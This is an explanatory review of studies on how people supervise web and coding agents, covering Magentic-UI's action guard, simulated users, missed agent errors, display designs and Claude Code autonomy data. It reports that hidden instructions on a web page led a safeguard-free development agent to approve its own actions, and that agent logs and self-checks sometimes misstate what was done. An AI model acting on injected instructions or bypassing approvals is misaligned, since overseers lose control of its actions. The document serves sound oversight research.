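The researchers attribute the whole improvement to predicting interventions, because the underlying agent was the same. But PlowPilot also freed people from approving or watching each step, which alone might have pleased them. When asked whether they finished faster than they would have without the agent, users gave CowPilot a neutral 4.05 out of 7 and PlowPilot 5.25. A fairer comparison would randomly assign people to PlowPilot or to an agent that asks equally often but at random moments.

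### Plans, guards and requests for help

Microsoft's Magentic-UI gives people several ways to supervise without watching everything. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how a task proceeds:

1. The system writes a plan as a list of plain-language steps. The user can edit it and must accept it before work starts. This is called co-planning.
2. The agents carry out the plan in a browser that the user can see and take over at any time.
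3. Before each action, an "action guard" decides whether to ask for approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling never does. For a click, which might do anything, a model makes the decision.
4. If the agents get stuck, they can ask the user for help, but their instructions tell them to try everything else first.

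Co-planning moves some of the user's effort to the start, when changes are easy to make. If the user knows that the hotel's own site has better cancellation terms than a travel agency's, they can say so before the agent opens the wrong site. But a plan can't include a choice nobody foresaw, and people in the Magentic-UI user study often wanted to change the plan halfway through.

The researchers measured the value of user help on 162 GAIA questions, with language models simulating the user. The agents ran on GPT-4o. One simulated user was o4-mini, a stronger model. The other was also GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for solving each question.

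| Set-up | Questions answered correctly | Questions where the agents asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | – |
| Stronger model as the user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| Same model with a written plan | 51.9% | 10% |

The increase of more than 20 points in the success rate may not come only from help with one question in ten, because the simulated user also gave feedback on the plan and supplied a final answer when the agents produced none. The user with the written plan supplied final answers for 18% of the questions, or about 29, while the total gain was about 35 questions. Some of those answers may have been wrong, so their share of the gain is unknown, but it could be large.

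The written plans often contained the answer, too. Mozannar and colleagues adjusted the simulated user's instructions to stop it from giving answers away, but it still gave them away in 6% of the cases where the agents produced a final answer. A real hotel customer has private knowledge, such as their budget, but doesn't usually have a worked solution.

### Why simulated users are weak evidence

Mozannar and colleagues call their results with simulated users a lower bound on the value of human help, because a real person can step in at any time, not just when asked. That would be true if real people were otherwise at least as helpful as the simulated users, but a simulated user is always available, reads every message and never gets bored.

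*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, giving more information at the start and objecting less often when a conversation went wrong. They also tended to rate the agent more favourably. Tests that use only simulated users might therefore never include someone who leaves out details such as travel dates and then complains about the result.

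*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on shop-assistance tasks changed by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the user. Compared with tests using real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, tests using simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so there is no simple correction for the error.

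Both comparisons make it hard to treat Magentic-UI's 51.9% as a prediction of what real users would achieve, although neither involved people taking over a browser.

### What people wanted from Magentic-UI

Twelve people with some experience with agents used Magentic-UI for an hour, running three tasks at once. They rated it fairly easy to use, but only five said they would like to use it frequently. One said that watching the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and several wanted agents to work in the background.

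Six of the 12 saw no need to approve adding an item to a basket, but people did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Besides approving or rejecting an action, four wanted the option to tell the agent what to do instead. In the hotel example, a user who sees the wrong dates would want to reply "make it May", because a plain rejection leaves the agent to infer the reason.

Four also asked for a way to return to a completed step, change it and continue from there. A rewind started by a person could work better than one started by a critic because the person can say exactly what was wrong, but it would have the same limits if the agent had already made a payment.

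An agent must not be able to approve its own actions. In a development version of Magentic-UI with the safeguards turned off, hidden instructions on a web page got the agent to log in to Magentic-UI's interface and do exactly that. None of the 24 attack scenarios succeeded with the default safeguards on.

### What people check and what they miss

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of whether people notice an agent's mistakes. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. (The first seems to draw on the same sessions as the Magentic-UI user study, since the tasks and several quotations match.)

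In the first study, people and agents together got these results:

| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Participants could easily check the pizza order by looking at the basket. In the one failure, the agent's log listed three added items, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two. The problem in the aquarium task was harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

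Some people saw a warning sign and carried on. One noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial site and decided to trust it anyway. Others looked closely only if the final answer seemed odd, so they would have missed a wrong price that looked plausible.

In the second study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. But a reasonable process can contain one bad step. An agent can search for the hotel, enter the dates, choose a room and pay, and still book the wrong night because it entered the wrong date.

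People also miss hidden errors in code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a failure that the tests revealed, and sometimes a defect that passed the tests. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling very confident, either because they made only general checks or because they saw evidence of the defect and misread it.

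In earlier interviews for the same work, people said they checked less after an agent had succeeded several times. One person started checking carefully again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People may therefore check a web agent's eleventh hotel booking less carefully if the first ten were correct.

### Changing the display

Better displays can direct people's attention. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of summarising an agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, such as "no guests will use the membership".

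| Display | Wrong answers caught | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. The flowchart's poor result fits people's tendency to trust a reasonable process.

The third study was better controlled. The researchers combined the specification and the full record of the agent's work in a new display, which linked each requirement to the relevant screenshot and showed whether the requirement was met, unknown or contradicted. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

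| Measure | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, out of 48 | 35 | 37 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts follow from the published averages. The new display didn't help people catch any more errors. They found the errors about 40 seconds sooner with it, though with so few people this could be chance. It also made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

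The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent was wrong about having met it. If a hotel agent misread June as May, the user would see a tick beside "correct dates" and have less reason to check them. As with confirmations, taking the date directly from the checkout page would avoid this. Listing assumptions seems more clearly useful, because it tells people about choices they might not know the agent had made.

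*Babysitting AI Agents* similarly recommends organising the record around what the user expected instead of providing a raw list of actions.

Displays can help more when problems are visible. *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small colour-coded window to show the state of a background agent. A model compares screenshots from before and after each action to judge whether the action worked. The window is green while things go well, turns yellow after four errors in a row and orange after seven. After nine, it turns red and the system pauses the agent. When the user returns, Sidekick replays the agent's main actions with a spoken or written summary, and the agent stays paused until the replay ends.

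Thirty people used Sidekick to monitor an agent filling in a spreadsheet while they answered arithmetic questions. They did better overall with Sidekick than with either of two text displays because they noticed the agent's errors and stepped in sooner, and their arithmetic didn't suffer. These thresholds suit a spreadsheet, where most errors can be undone, but not a payment.

### How supervision changes with experience

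The studies so far lasted an hour or two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers much longer use, but of Claude Code, a coding tool. It measured how people's habits differed with experience:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions where the agent could act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

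A turn is one stretch of work by the agent. "Newer" means fewer than 50 sessions for approvals and around 10 for interruptions. The approval rate passes 40% at about 750 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether experienced users step in at the right moments. They may also give the agent harder tasks, which would need more interruptions anyway. New users' habit of approving each action partly reflects the product's default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as asking for approval of every file change and command. The data were collected before an automatic reviewer took over most of those approvals.

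People interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, though Anthropic notes that it may not have asked at the right times.

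Claude classified the reasons and the complexity of the tasks, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying sessions to check.

A separate sample of 998,481 tool calls came from customers who build their own agents on Claude. Claude classified 73% as having a person involved in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper limit because Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, but a task can contain many calls. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, a task with 64 calls would have about a 40% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992⁶⁴). They probably cluster in certain tasks, such as sending emails. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the rate for web agents that shop and book could be much higher.

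Letting an agent run and interrupting it later is safer in coding than on a booking site, because a programmer can test the agent's code and restore the old version before anyone uses the new one.

### What a person adds, and what it costs

Whether human help is worthwhile depends mostly on how visible the failure is:

| Failure | What a person adds | Cost in attention |
|---|---|---|
| The agent loops or can't use a menu | Often fixes it in a step or two | Small if the agent asks, constant if the person has to notice |
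| The site wants a login or CAPTCHA | Can usually get past it | A minute or so |
| The agent lacks a preference | Supplies it | One question, ideally before the work starts |
| The agent misreads a date or guesses a price | Misses it much of the time | Several minutes of checking |
| The agent is about to pay or send something | Can stop it, if they read the details | One approval |

People can't always get past a CAPTCHA, either. Two Magentic-UI users took over the browser to solve one, and the site still rejected them.

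As agents improve, a person who watches them constantly rescues fewer tasks in the same time. In CowCorpus, a set task took about two minutes, including 24 seconds with the person in control, so watching ten tasks takes about 20 minutes. If the agent completes 48% alone and a person raises this to 95%, as in the CowPilot test, the person rescues 4.7 of the ten tasks, or one about every four minutes. If a newer agent completes 90% alone and the person rescues the same share of its failures, they rescue only 0.9 tasks in 20 minutes, or one about every 22 minutes. It would then usually be quicker to let the agent fail and do the task by hand, unless the failure causes damage.

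The remaining failures will probably be harder to spot as well. GPT-4o was the agent in the CowPilot, CowCorpus and simulated-user tests, and many of its failures were obvious, like getting stuck in a loop. Stronger agents get stuck less, so a larger share of their failures are misread pages and wrong assumptions. In the controlled study, people spent nearly four minutes on each answer and still caught only about half of the wrong ones.

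It therefore makes sense to ask people only questions that they can answer better than the agent. A user who is told "Please review this booking" is likely to just glance at a page that looks fine. Answering "Is there a $400 charge from the hotel on your card today?" takes about a minute and doesn't require the user to find the agent's mistake.
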